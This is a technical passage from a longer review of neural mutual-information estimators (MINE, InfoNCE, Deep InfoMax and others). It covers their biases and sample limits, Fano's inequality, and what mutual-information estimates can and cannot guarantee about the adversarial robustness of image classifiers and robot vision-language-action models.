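The gradient of the logarithm in step 4 is biased when batches are small, because it divides by the average of e^T, which a small batch estimates poorly. To correct this, Belghazi and colleagues replace the batch average with a running average over many batches. In their tests on correlated Gaussian variables, MINE was about as accurate as a nearest-neighbour method for one-dimensional variables and clearly more accurate for twenty-dimensional ones. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient can also pass through the critic into the classifier, which lets a defender train the classifier to raise or lower the estimate.

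The formula gives a lower bound only if both averages are exact. With a finite batch, the logarithm of the average is too small in expectation, and because MINE subtracts it, the estimate is too high. An imperfect critic lowers the estimate. MINE's estimates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*.

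They can also be very erratic. Sometimes a shuffled pair happens to fit together well, and its exponentiated score dominates the batch. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) describes the variance as growing exponentially with the mutual information, both for this estimator and for NWJ, which replaces the logarithm with a simpler expression and so does give a true lower bound on average. Another variant, SMILE, clips the scores before exponentiating them, which steadies the estimate but adds bias.

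### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns the task into a multiple-choice test. The critic receives an image and all K outputs in the batch, and has to pick the output that belongs to the image. A softmax over its K scores gives a probability for each output. The estimate is

ln K + average of ln( probability given to the correct output )

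If the critic assigns each of the K outputs in a batch the same probability, 1/K, the InfoNCE estimate is zero. If it always assigns the correct output a probability of one half, the estimate for a batch of 1,024 is 6.93 − 0.69 = 6.24 nats. Because no probability can exceed 1, the estimate can never exceed ln K, which is 6.93 nats for this batch, however strong the dependence. The original derivation of the bound used an approximation, but Poole and colleagues proved without it that InfoNCE is, on average, a lower bound on mutual information.

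InfoNCE estimates vary much less than MINE estimates because the correct pair's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, so no single pair can dominate. However, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the batch size. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true value is likely to lie above this limit for inputs such as natural images. The limit rises slowly with batch size. Raising it to 10.8 nats would require a batch of 50,000 pairs, for which the critic would have to produce 2.5 billion scores.

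Poole and colleagues also constructed a family of estimators between InfoNCE and NWJ. A parameter α between 0 and 1 raises the ceiling to ln(K/α), which is 11.5 nats for K = 1,024 and α = 0.01, but lowering α increases the variance toward that of NWJ.

Whether the ceiling matters depends on the output. A predicted class on CIFAR-10 can have at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, of mutual information with any other variable, so even a modest batch is enough. The mutual information can be far higher when the output is a full set of logits.

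### Scoring patches of an image

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, designed a critic for images. Their method, Deep InfoMax, trains a network without labels by increasing the estimated mutual information between an image and the network's output. They found that estimating the information over the whole image often gave features of little use for classification. A network with limited capacity can increase the estimate by passing on any information about the image, including noise in a few pixels.

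Their local version compares the output with one patch at a time. Partway through, an image network holds a grid of M × M feature vectors, each of which describes one region of the image. The critic scores each of these vectors against the network's final feature vector. For shuffled pairs, it scores the same final vector against the grid from another image. The objective is the average over all M² positions:

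(1/M²) · Σᵢ Î( patch i ; output )

where Î is the estimate for one position. Information about noise in one corner raises only one term of the sum, while information about an object that fills the image raises many. The objective therefore favours content that patches share.

Deep InfoMax can use the MINE or InfoNCE objective, but Hjelm and colleagues also tried a third, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is another measure of how far two distributions differ:

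average over matched pairs of [ −ln(1 + e^(−T)) ] − average over shuffled pairs of [ ln(1 + e^T) ]

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier with its sign reversed. They found it more stable than the Donsker-Varadhan objective. It also worked well with few shuffled pairs, while the other two objectives needed many. InfoNCE often gave better features for later classification tasks, but its advantage shrank on harder data.

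The Jensen-Shannon objective does not give a value in nats, which is a drawback for measurement. Hjelm and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to increase the mutual information, not measure it. The table compares the objectives on the cat-and-dog example, where the true mutual information is 0.368 nats, assuming a perfect critic and exact averages.

| Objective | Independent variables | Cat-and-dog example | Highest possible value | In nats? |
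|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0 | 0.368 | none | yes |
| NWJ | 0 | 0.368 | none | yes |
| InfoNCE | 0 | approaches 0.368 as the batch grows | ln K | yes, below the ceiling |
| Jensen-Shannon | −1.386 | −1.183 | 0 | no |

A Jensen-Shannon score can rank two networks, but it is not an amount of information, so ratios and sums of scores are not meaningful. The score can be converted to mutual information because the perfect critic for this objective is again ln[p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))]. As long as the trained critic is close to perfect, averaging its outputs over matched pairs gives the mutual information in nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues describe a recent estimator, f-DIME, that separates training from measurement in this way.

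Even when each term in the local average is in nats, the average over patches is at most the information that the whole image carries about the output, and often much less. Each patch is computed from the image, so by the data processing inequality it can't carry more information about the output than the image does.

### How much a finite sample can certify

All these methods have to work with a finite number of images. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to any method, neural or not. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number B. Suppose also that B is safe: for every possible distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N of at least 50, whatever distribution the samples come from, with probability at least 0.96

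B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

For 50,000 images, the right side is 2 × 10.82 + 5, or about 26.6 nats (38 bits). Even if the true mutual information is 200 nats, a safe method is unlikely to certify more than 26.6. Doubling the dataset adds only 1.4 nats. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion images.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a safe lower bound on mutual information is also a safe lower bound on entropy. For a variable with an enormous number of rare values, the proof builds a look-alike distribution by replacing the rarest with kN² equally likely values, where k is a constant and N is the number of draws. A repeat among these rare values is unlikely under either distribution, so we can't reliably tell the two apart from a sample. But the look-alike's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant.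 A bound that is safe for every distribution must be safe for the look-alike too, so it can't be higher than that.

If a MINE critic scores every matched pair in the sample F and every shuffled pair in it 0, the estimate is F, which can be arbitrarily large. But if one in N of all possible shuffled pairs should score F, a sample of N shuffled pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of them. Those unseen pairs would raise the true average of e^T, where T is the critic's score, to at least e^F/N. A safe estimate must allow for this, so it can be no higher than F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 images.

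This contradicts a theorem of Belghazi and colleagues that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in the proof. The proof applies an inequality that depends on the range of a variable, but it uses the range of T instead of the range of e^T. With the correct range, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the critic's maximum score.

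To avoid this limit, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(A) and H(A|B) separately, by training one model to predict A alone and another to predict A from B. Each model's average loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and a moderate sample is enough to measure even a large loss well. The difference between the two losses estimates the mutual information, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound and may be too high or too low. In their synthetic experiments, this estimate was more accurate than the existing lower bounds.

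Another way is to make assumptions about the distribution. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites an error bound for MINE-type estimators that holds for sufficiently regular distributions with bounded values. With n samples, d dimensions and a critic of k neurons, the error is of the order of

√(d/k) + d^(3/2) (log k)^7 / √n

The first term is the error from the critic's inability to represent the best score, and the second is the sampling error. The bound shrinks as n grows and does not increase exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it is still too large to be useful for raw images. For d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, d^(3/2)/√n alone is about 760, before including the logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

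If the output is only the predicted class, the true mutual information is at most 2.30 nats, well below the limit of 26.6. The limit becomes a problem for logits, which could carry a lot of information about the particular photograph.

### Lowering an estimate without lowering the information

A lower bound works well for raising natural information but poorly for lowering adversarial information. If the bound rises to 3 nats, the true value is at least 3 nats, but the true value can stay high while the bound falls.

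For a fixed critic T with exact averages, the difference between the true value and the Donsker-Varadhan bound is itself a KL divergence:

I(A;B) − bound = KL( p(a,b) ‖ p(a) p(b) e^(T(a,b)) / c )

where c is the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. The second distribution is the one for which T would be the perfect critic. The bound falls when A and B become less dependent, but it also falls when their relationship changes into one that the critic does not recognise.

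The cat-and-dog example gives an extreme case. If the perfect critic from before stays fixed while the prediction switches from agreeing with the label 90% of the time to disagreeing 90% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.368 nats, but the bound falls to 0.1 × 0.588 − 0.9 × 1.609, or −1.39 nats. In practice, a defender keeps retraining the critic alongside the classifier, and so would soon detect a reversal this crude but might miss a subtler change.

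Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, found this problem in research on privacy. They studied six methods that alter motion-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. Each method trains its alterations against an adversarial network that predicts the hidden attributes. They expressed the information this network misses as an average KL divergence between the true probabilities of an attribute and the network's predictions.

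To find out how much information about gender and identity remained, they trained new classifiers on the altered recordings after each method had finished. They scored classifiers on a scale where 0% is chance accuracy and 100% is the accuracy achievable on unaltered data. On gender, the networks trained alongside the six methods scored between 0.0% and 18.2%, while the new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. On identity, the original networks scored at most 7.3%, and the new classifiers scored between 30.8% and 49.8%.

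The same check can be applied to adversarial information by freezing the classifier, training a new critic from scratch, and comparing its estimate with the old critic's. A higher estimate would reveal the problem, but a low one could just mean that the new critic is weak too.

An upper bound is a better reply, since the true value cannot be above it. Poole and colleagues describe one for networks with random noise in their output, where the distribution p(z|x̃) of outputs for a given input is known:

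I(X̃;Z) ≤ average over inputs x̃ of KL( p(z|x̃) ‖ q(z) )

Here q can be any distribution over outputs, and the bound is exact if q matches the true frequency of each output. Information bottleneck methods often use this type of bound. A simple choice of q is the average of p(z|x̃) over the other inputs in the batch. Including the input itself in that average gives a lower bound instead, so a single batch can provide both upper and lower bounds without a critic.

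Adversarial information is harder to bound this way. Even if p(z|x̃) is known, the corresponding distribution for a perturbation, p(z|n), depends on all the images that might have received that perturbation. Since I(N;Z) is at most I(X̃;Z), one can lower the upper bound on I(X̃;Z) instead, but that also limits the natural information. For a network without noise, p(z|x̃) is concentrated at a single point, so the bound is infinite.

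### Infinite information in deterministic networks

The infinite bound is correct for most standard networks, because the mutual information between the input and any later layer is itself infinite. A real number has endless digits, so it can encode any amount of detail about the input. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that this holds for almost every choice of weights under two mild conditions. The inputs must have a continuous density over at least some region, and the activation function, the nonlinear step in each artificial neuron, must never flatten out completely, which is true of sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU.

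The theorem does not cover the ReLU function, which many image networks use, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and can therefore collapse a whole region of inputs to one point. But the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and output equals the entropy of the output. This entropy is infinite if the output varies continuously over even part of its range, as a ReLU network's logits normally do.

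Real datasets are finite, so the mutual information is finite too. If X is equally likely to be any of n images and no two images produce exactly the same output, the output identifies the image and the mutual information is ln n. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a dataset with 2^12 inputs, where it is 8.3 nats. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it would be 9.2 nats, whether the network had random weights, was well trained or was robust.

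Yet researchers had measured mutual information in deterministic networks and seen it change during training. They used binning, which rounds each neuron's output to one of a limited number of values. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves from one such experiment with different bin sizes. With small bins, the curves settled at 8.3 nats. With larger bins, they rose and fell during training. The true value was constant, so the rounding must have caused these changes.

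The entropy of the rounded output still measures how tightly outputs cluster, on a scale set by the bin size. If two images produce nearly equal outputs, large bins give them the same rounded value, which lowers the entropy.

Goldfeld and colleagues also studied networks with Gaussian noise added to the output of every hidden neuron. The noise hides the finest digits, so the mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. It roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. In one example, a single neuron has four possible inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If all four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the information is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. It drops to 0.56 nats if the three outputs from one class are so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable. By the same reasoning, a classifier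 that packed 10,000 test images into ten tight, equal clusters would have about 2.3 nats, compared with 9.2 if every image remained distinguishable.

They think the noise should be part of the network's normal operation, so that the measured quantity describes the system people use. Small amounts of noise add few errors. On handwritten digits, their network made an average of 50 errors without noise, 50 with a noise level of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. But less noise makes estimation harder, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer. In one experiment, keeping the error below about 0.8 nats required 4 billion samples in theory, although 4 million were enough in practice.

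Another remedy, proposed by Amjad and Geiger, is to include the decision rule and treat the predicted class as the output, so that the information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. They warn that noise and decision rules only partly solve the problem. Any reversible transformation of a deterministic layer leaves its mutual information unchanged, even if it moves two classes so close together that a tiny disturbance confuses them.

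A neural estimator applied to an ordinary classifier returns a finite value rather than infinity because its critic cannot resolve the finest digits. Abdelaleem and colleagues observe that training time sets the smallest scale the critic resolves. Stopping early smooths over real structure, while stopping late lets the critic memorise individual samples. The critic's design and training therefore set the resolution of the estimate, as the bin size or noise level does in other methods. If the estimates for two deterministic classifiers differ on the same images, the difference reflects how their outputs cluster at the scale the critic can resolve. This may still be worth measuring, but only if the critics have the same design, training and data.

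### Which estimators work where

Until recently, most tests of these estimators used simple distributions with few dimensions and unlimited fresh samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested harder cases. They took ten pairs of correlated numbers and passed each side through a fixed random network to produce two 500-dimensional variables. When the true mutual information was 4 bits, InfoNCE and SMILE both came close with only a few hundred samples. At 8 bits, InfoNCE stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits for a batch of 128, while SMILE's estimate rose far above the true value as the sample grew. Estimates stayed accurate with a version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal representations and penalises the information they keep.

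The number of dimensions in the data mattered less than the number of underlying dimensions through which the two variables were related. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits of information over 100 underlying dimensions instead of ten, InfoNCE recovered only part of it even with about 100,000 samples, and gave no reliable estimate with 500 samples. Their analysis suggests that the required number of samples grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions, divided by the amount of information.

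They also propose a procedure for catching failures:

1. Train the critic while tracking the estimate on held-out data, which rises at first and then collapses as the critic starts to memorise. Choose the moment when it peaks, and report the estimate on the training data at that moment.
2. Repeat this with the data divided into two, three and more equal parts, up to ten, and see how the estimate changes as each part gets smaller.
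3. If the estimates lie on a straight line, extend it to the value expected for unlimited data. If they curve, report that estimation has failed.

To test this on images, they made pairs of handwritten digits that had only their label in common, so the true mutual information was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On similar pairs from CIFAR-10, the estimates from an estimator trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When the critic received features from a pretrained image network, the estimate quickly settled near 3 bits. If the critic is too limited or its training is unstable, the estimates can lie on a straight line and still be wrong.

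*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) compares three families of estimators and concludes there is "no universal winner". Besides MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, it tests two nearest-neighbour methods, KSG and WKL, and two versions of MINDE. MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It measures how much knowing one variable changes the way the model removes noise from the other.

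The table gives the errors, in nats, in four of their image tests. The true values are in the headings.

| Estimator | Raw digits, shared label (2.3) | Raw digits, related brightness (5) | CIFAR-10, 16 features (2.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 features (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
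| WKL | too slow | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINDE, conditional | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE, joint | unstable | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

Even the best estimators made sizeable errors on raw pixels, and the critic-based estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 images. The critic-based estimators were almost exact after another network had compressed the images into features. InfoNCE was too slow on raw digits because its critic processed every pair of images in a batch. A critic that encodes each image once and then compares the codes would need much less computation.

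Outside the image tests, nearest-neighbour methods beat the critic-based ones in low dimensions and needed far less computing. The diffusion-based estimators did best when the mutual information was large. In one 64-dimensional test with a true value of 128 nats, the conditional version of MINDE gave an estimate of about 100 when the variables were Gaussian. Its estimate was only 50 when Foresti and colleagues rescaled each variable to a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The diffusion-based estimators also needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

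Even with a good method and plenty of data, limited numerical precision can cause errors. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.56 nats. An error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, would change this value substantially. Foresti and colleagues noticed that many of their estimates levelled off near 6.56 nats.

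A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs only ten logits, but each image or perturbation has 3,072 values. The benchmarks suggest compressing the images and perturbations first. This is reasonable for clean images, because a pretrained network keeps most of the information that identifies the class, but it is risky for perturbations. Compression can only lose information, and a network trained on clean photographs may discard or distort a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Neither group tested its estimators on adversarial perturbations, so the estimators' error on them is unknown. If the link between perturbation and output is spread over hundreds of dimensions, the results of Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest that a critic trained on 50,000 images would miss much of it.

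## What mutual information can guarantee about robust accuracy

Even an exact measurement of mutual information would give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier can't be accurate under attack if its predictions share little information with the correct labels, but its predictions can share a lot of information with the labels and still be wrong every time.

### Fano's inequality

The limit comes from an inequality that Robert Fano proposed in 1952. Let Y be the correct label, equally likely to be any of M classes, and let Ŷ be the prediction. In the standard form, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*,

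probability of error ≥ 1 − ( I(Y;Ŷ) + ln 2 ) / ln M

Before the prediction is known, the uncertainty about the label is ln M. Errors can be rare only if the prediction removes nearly all of this uncertainty.

To see where this comes from, suppose someone knows the prediction and wants to find out the label. They first ask whether the prediction was right. If the error rate is e, the answer is worth at most H₂(e), the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e. If the prediction was wrong, the label is one of the other M − 1 classes, and naming it takes at most ln(M − 1) more. On average, then,

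H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(e) + e ln(M − 1)

*Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) states Fano's inequality in this sharper form. The standard form follows if we replace H₂(e) by its largest value, ln 2, and ln(M − 1) by ln M. With ten classes, the two forms give these ceilings on accuracy:

| Information between label and prediction | Ceiling, standard form | Ceiling, sharper form |
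|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 nats | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.08 nats | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 1.61 nats | 100% | 86.5% |
| 2.30 nats | 100% | 100% |

The standard form is weakest when mutual information is low. A prediction that shares no information with the label is a blind guess, which is right 10% of the time, but the standard form allows an accuracy of up to 30.1%. Above 1.61 nats, it places no limit on accuracy.

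### Full information and no correct answers

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, numbered 0 to 9, and an attack makes it answer c + 1 for every image of class c, and 0 for every image of class 9. Its accuracy is 0%. But each prediction identifies the label exactly, so the mutual information between them is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the same as for a perfect classifier. Fano's inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 100% on accuracy, which holds for any classifier.

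Mutual information also puts an upper limit on error, but for a different classifier. This classifier is a decoder that takes the model's output and picks the most probable label, given how labels and outputs are jointly distributed under this particular attack. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) credits Kovalevskij with the first upper limit on such a decoder's error rate, in 1965. Hellman and Raviv derived a simple version, in which the error rate is at most half the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label once the output is known. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists their result among the known bounds. In the example no uncertainty remains, so the decoder makes no errors when it subtracts one from each answer.

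With less information the guarantee is much weaker. If the output and the label share 1.08 nats, Kovalevskij's limit and the sharper form of Fano's inequality guarantee only that the best decoder's accuracy is between 29.7% and 71.5%. A defender also can't rely on such a decoder, because the attacker can switch to a different attack in response.

An accuracy of 0% requires some mutual information between prediction and label. If the two are independent, accuracy with ten equally likely classes is exactly 10%. Setting e = 1 in the sharper form shows that zero accuracy requires at least ln 10 − ln 9, or about 0.105 nats. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) proves a two-sided bound of this kind for any bounded measure of loss. When the information is low, the average loss must be close to a benchmark.

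Some results in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) show both kinds of failure. It tests eight image networks, seven of which learned their features without labels. Their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was between 91.0% and 94.7%. One PGD attack reduced accuracy to at most 0.03%. One universal attack, which adds the same pattern to every image, reduced it to between 9.99% and 11.15%, with four of the networks at exactly 10.00%. A network would score 10.00% if it gave every test image the same label, and its predictions would then carry no information. The universal attack may therefore remove more information than the PGD attack, even though it lowers accuracy less.

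### Representation vulnerability

Zhu and colleagues used Fano's inequality to limit what a classifier can achieve with a given set of features. They split the classifier into a representation g, which turns an image into features, and a smaller classifier that turns the features into a label. In this part of the section, Z stands for the features. They define the vulnerability of g at perturbation size ε as

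RV(g) = maximum over allowed perturbations of [ I(X;g(X)) − I(X̃;g(X̃)) ]

Both terms are standard mutual information, the first for clean images and the second for images that the attacker has moved by at most ε each. The vulnerability is never negative, because the attacker may leave the images unchanged. Subtracting it from the clean information gives the worst-case information, the lowest value of I(X̃;Z) that an allowed attack can produce.

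For a deterministic representation, both terms equal the entropy of the features, so the attacker in this definition tries to make the features of different images identical, regardless of their labels. The attack that shifts every predicted class up by one would not lower the information in the predictions.

In one simple case, Zhu and colleagues could tie vulnerability closely to accuracy. Two equally likely classes form two bell-shaped clouds of points that mirror each other about the origin. The representation reports only on which side of a plane through the origin a point lies, and the classifier on top can either keep the two answers or swap them. Let G be the adversarial gap, the rise in the error rate under attack, for the better of these two classifiers. For gaps of up to one half,

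H₂(½) − H₂(½ − G/2) ≤ RV(g) ≤ H₂(½) − H₂(½ − G)

(The printed theorem has the two limits reversed, but the proof gives this order.) For example, if an attack raises the error rate from 10% to 50%, G is 0.4 and the vulnerability must be between 0.12 and 0.53 bits. Low vulnerability in a representation therefore guarantees a small gap, and high vulnerability rules one out.

For general data they proved only one direction. If the M labels are equally likely, then for every classifier built on g,

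adversarial risk ≥ 1 − ( worst-case information + ln 2 ) / ln M

Adversarial risk is the error rate against the worst allowed perturbation of each image. The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any allowed attack. The adversarial risk is at least the error rate under this attack.
2. By Fano's inequality, that error rate is at least 1 − (I(Y;Ŷ) + ln 2)/ln M.
3. The label can affect the prediction only through the perturbed image and then the features. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(X̃;Z).
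4. This holds for every allowed attack, so it holds for the one that leaves the least information.

The third step loosens the bound the most, because features also carry information about the background, the lighting and the animal's pose, and the bound counts all of it as if it helped identify the class. High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness, as Zhu and colleagues put it, but not sufficient.

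The bound can be loose even if Z is only the predicted class. Suppose an attacker can make a ten-class network call 60% of test images "cat", with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes. The entropy of the predictions is 1.55 nats, so the standard ceiling on accuracy is 97.5% and the sharper one is 85%. Simple counting gives a ceiling of 50%, because only 10% of the images are cats and so at least half of the predictions are wrong.

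### Is 77% really a ceiling?

To estimate the worst-case information, Zhu and colleagues combined the MINE estimator with PGD. Their algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of images and run PGD on them against the critic (seven steps for CIFAR-10), so as to lower the MINE estimate.
2. Change the critic's weights by one step in the direction that raises the estimate on the perturbed images.
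3. Repeat with new batches, and keep the critic that gave the highest estimate.
4. Perturb held-out images against this critic, without training it further, and report the average estimate.

They applied this to the logits of several CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. Among the adversarially trained networks, one called DenseNet121 had the highest worst-case information, 1.08 nats. Its ceiling is

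( 1.08 + 0.693 ) / 2.303 = 77.0%

Zhu and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory for CIFAR-10 and took it as evidence that adversarial training does not make representations robust enough. The ceilings were about 75% for the adversarially trained networks, whose measured robust accuracy was about 50%, and about 30% for ordinary networks, whose robust accuracy was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues described the bound as reasonably tight.

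The 30% figure deserves little weight, because the formula gives 30.1% for any network whose estimated information is zero. The 77.0% figure is more interesting. The best robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for this budget is 73.71%, from a network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The sharper form requires at least 1.15 nats of worst-case information for this accuracy, slightly more than the estimate for DenseNet121.

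But 77.0% is a real ceiling only if the true worst-case information is at most 1.08 nats, and the estimate can't establish that. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the estimate comes out too high and the ceiling stays valid. An imperfect critic, however, makes the MINE estimate too low, so the true ceiling may be higher than 77.0%. In step 4, PGD also attacks the critic, which is a neural network too and is no longer being trained. A perturbation that merely fools the critic then lowers the estimate as if it had destroyed information.

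The published estimates do appear to be too low. Zhu and colleagues' highest estimate for the logits of ordinary networks on clean images was 1.25 nats. Fano's inequality also applies to clean accuracy, so if that estimate were right, none of these networks could classify more than 84.4% of clean images correctly. Yet the simplest of their four network designs reached 86.3% with ordinary training. The sharper form of the inequality requires at least 1.60 nats for that accuracy, 0.35 more than the highest estimate. If the worst-case estimate for DenseNet121 is too low by the same amount, the ceiling on its accuracy rises from 77.0% to 92.2%.

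A second problem is that the exact clean information of a deterministic network is normally infinite, so its vulnerability is infinite or undefined and can't be used to rank networks. The worst-case information may still be finite, because an attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to match ten logits and might be able to give many images exactly the same output. If the attacker can only bring the outputs close together, the exact information stays high and the ceiling is 100%. Rounding the logits or adding noise makes the information finite, but the ceiling then holds only for classifiers that receive the rounded or noisy output.

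Zhu and colleagues plotted the estimated vulnerability of the logits against the gap between clean and robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks of several designs, trained either ordinarily or adversarially at 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower estimated vulnerability fairly consistently had smaller gaps. Adversarial training lowers both quantities, so mixing these groups would produce this pattern even if vulnerability had no influence of its own. The pattern is still a reason to think that the estimate reflects something relevant, even if its value in nats can't be trusted.

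### Training for worst-case information

The same estimate can serve as a training target. Zhu and colleagues started from an objective that rewards clean information and penalises vulnerability:

maximise over g: I(X;g(X)) − β · RV(g)

With β = 1 the clean information cancels, which leaves a max-min problem:

maximise over g [ minimum over allowed perturbations of I(X̃;g(X̃)) ]

This works like adversarial training, but with an estimate of mutual information in place of the loss on labels. The attacker perturbs the images to lower the estimate, and the defender updates the representation and the critic to raise it.

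For CIFAR-10 they trained a small encoder with 64 output features in this way and compared it with one trained by the standard method, Deep InfoMax, which raises the estimated information on clean images only. They used labels to train a two-layer classifier on top of each encoder, either on clean images or adversarially. The robust accuracies below are for seven-step PGD at 8/255.

| Encoder | Training of the classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
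|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Standard | adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case information | ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case information | ordinary, stopped early | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst-case information | adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Whole network trained with labels | ordinary | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Whole network trained with labels | adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

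With the standard encoder, adversarially training the classifier raised robust accuracy to only 15.1% and halved clean accuracy. With the worst-case encoder, a classifier trained without adversarial examples reached nearly the same robust accuracy, and an adversarially trained one reached 31.5%. When the classifier was linear instead of two-layer, adversarial training gave robust accuracies of 10.3% with the standard encoder and 25.2% with the worst-case encoder.

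The worst-case encoder also gave better clean accuracy than the standard one, 62.5% against 58.8%. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the information in robust features generalises better to new images. They did not find this advantage on MNIST's handwritten digits.

On three other datasets, the worst-case encoder again did much better than the standard encoder and worse than adversarial training with labels. With an adversarially trained classifier on top, it reached 60.6% robust accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.7% for training with labels. It reached 40.2% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 65.3%, and 70.4% on small images of clothing, compared with 77.6%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not enough to produce strongly robust models. They did not use AutoAttack, so these figures may be too high.

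We can't tell from these experiments how much of the gain comes from mutual information. Only the worst-case encoder was trained on perturbed images, and doing that with any reasonable objective might have improved on the standard encoder. A fairer comparison would use perturbed images for both encoders and change only the objective. Label-free adversarial training can use other objectives, as later work shows. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) applies it to SimCLR and EMP-SSL, two methods that train an encoder to give similar features to different crops or alterations of one image. There too, adversarially training the linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder made the full model more robust. A more efficient variant of the training needed fewer than ten passes through the data.

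### A bound for robot models

A newer result, from *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026), appears to limit both capability and robustness at once. The paper studies vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and return a robot's next movement. These models can be as fragile as image classifiers. Tai cites tests in which PGD at 16/255 cut the success rate of one, OpenVLA-7B, from 95% to under 5%.

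Let A* be the action that an expert demonstrated, A the model's action for the clean image, and Ã its action for the perturbed image. Tai defines

capability = I(A*;A)

robustness = I(A;Ã) − I(A;N)

Capability measures how much the model's action reveals about the expert's. The first part of robustness measures how much the attacked action still reveals about the clean one. Tai subtracts the second part, the leakage term, so that a model gets no credit for copying the perturbation into its action. The theorem is

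capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X̃)

and its proof adds up three facts:

1. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so I(A*;A) ≤ H(A*).
2. The clean action depends only on X and the attacked action only on X̃, so two uses of the data processing inequality give I(A;Ã) ≤ I(X;X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so −I(A;N) ≤ 0.

The proof caps capability and robustness separately and then adds the caps, so it doesn't support Tai's reading of the result as a trade-off, in which any gain in robustness within a fixed budget reduces capability. If rent can't exceed 900 dollars and food can't exceed 100, the two together can't exceed 1,000, but paying more rent doesn't require spending less on food. To establish a trade-off, a proof would have to show that raising one quantity lowers the highest possible value of the other.

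One of Tai's propositions shows that capability and robustness can both be as high as possible at the same time. In its example, the expert's action is the image itself, the model copies its input, and the perturbation is random noise independent of the image. Capability is then H(A*), robustness is I(X;X̃), and both sides of the theorem are equal. Tai uses this example to show that the bound is attainable, but it also shows that a model can reach the bound without sacrificing either capability or robustness.

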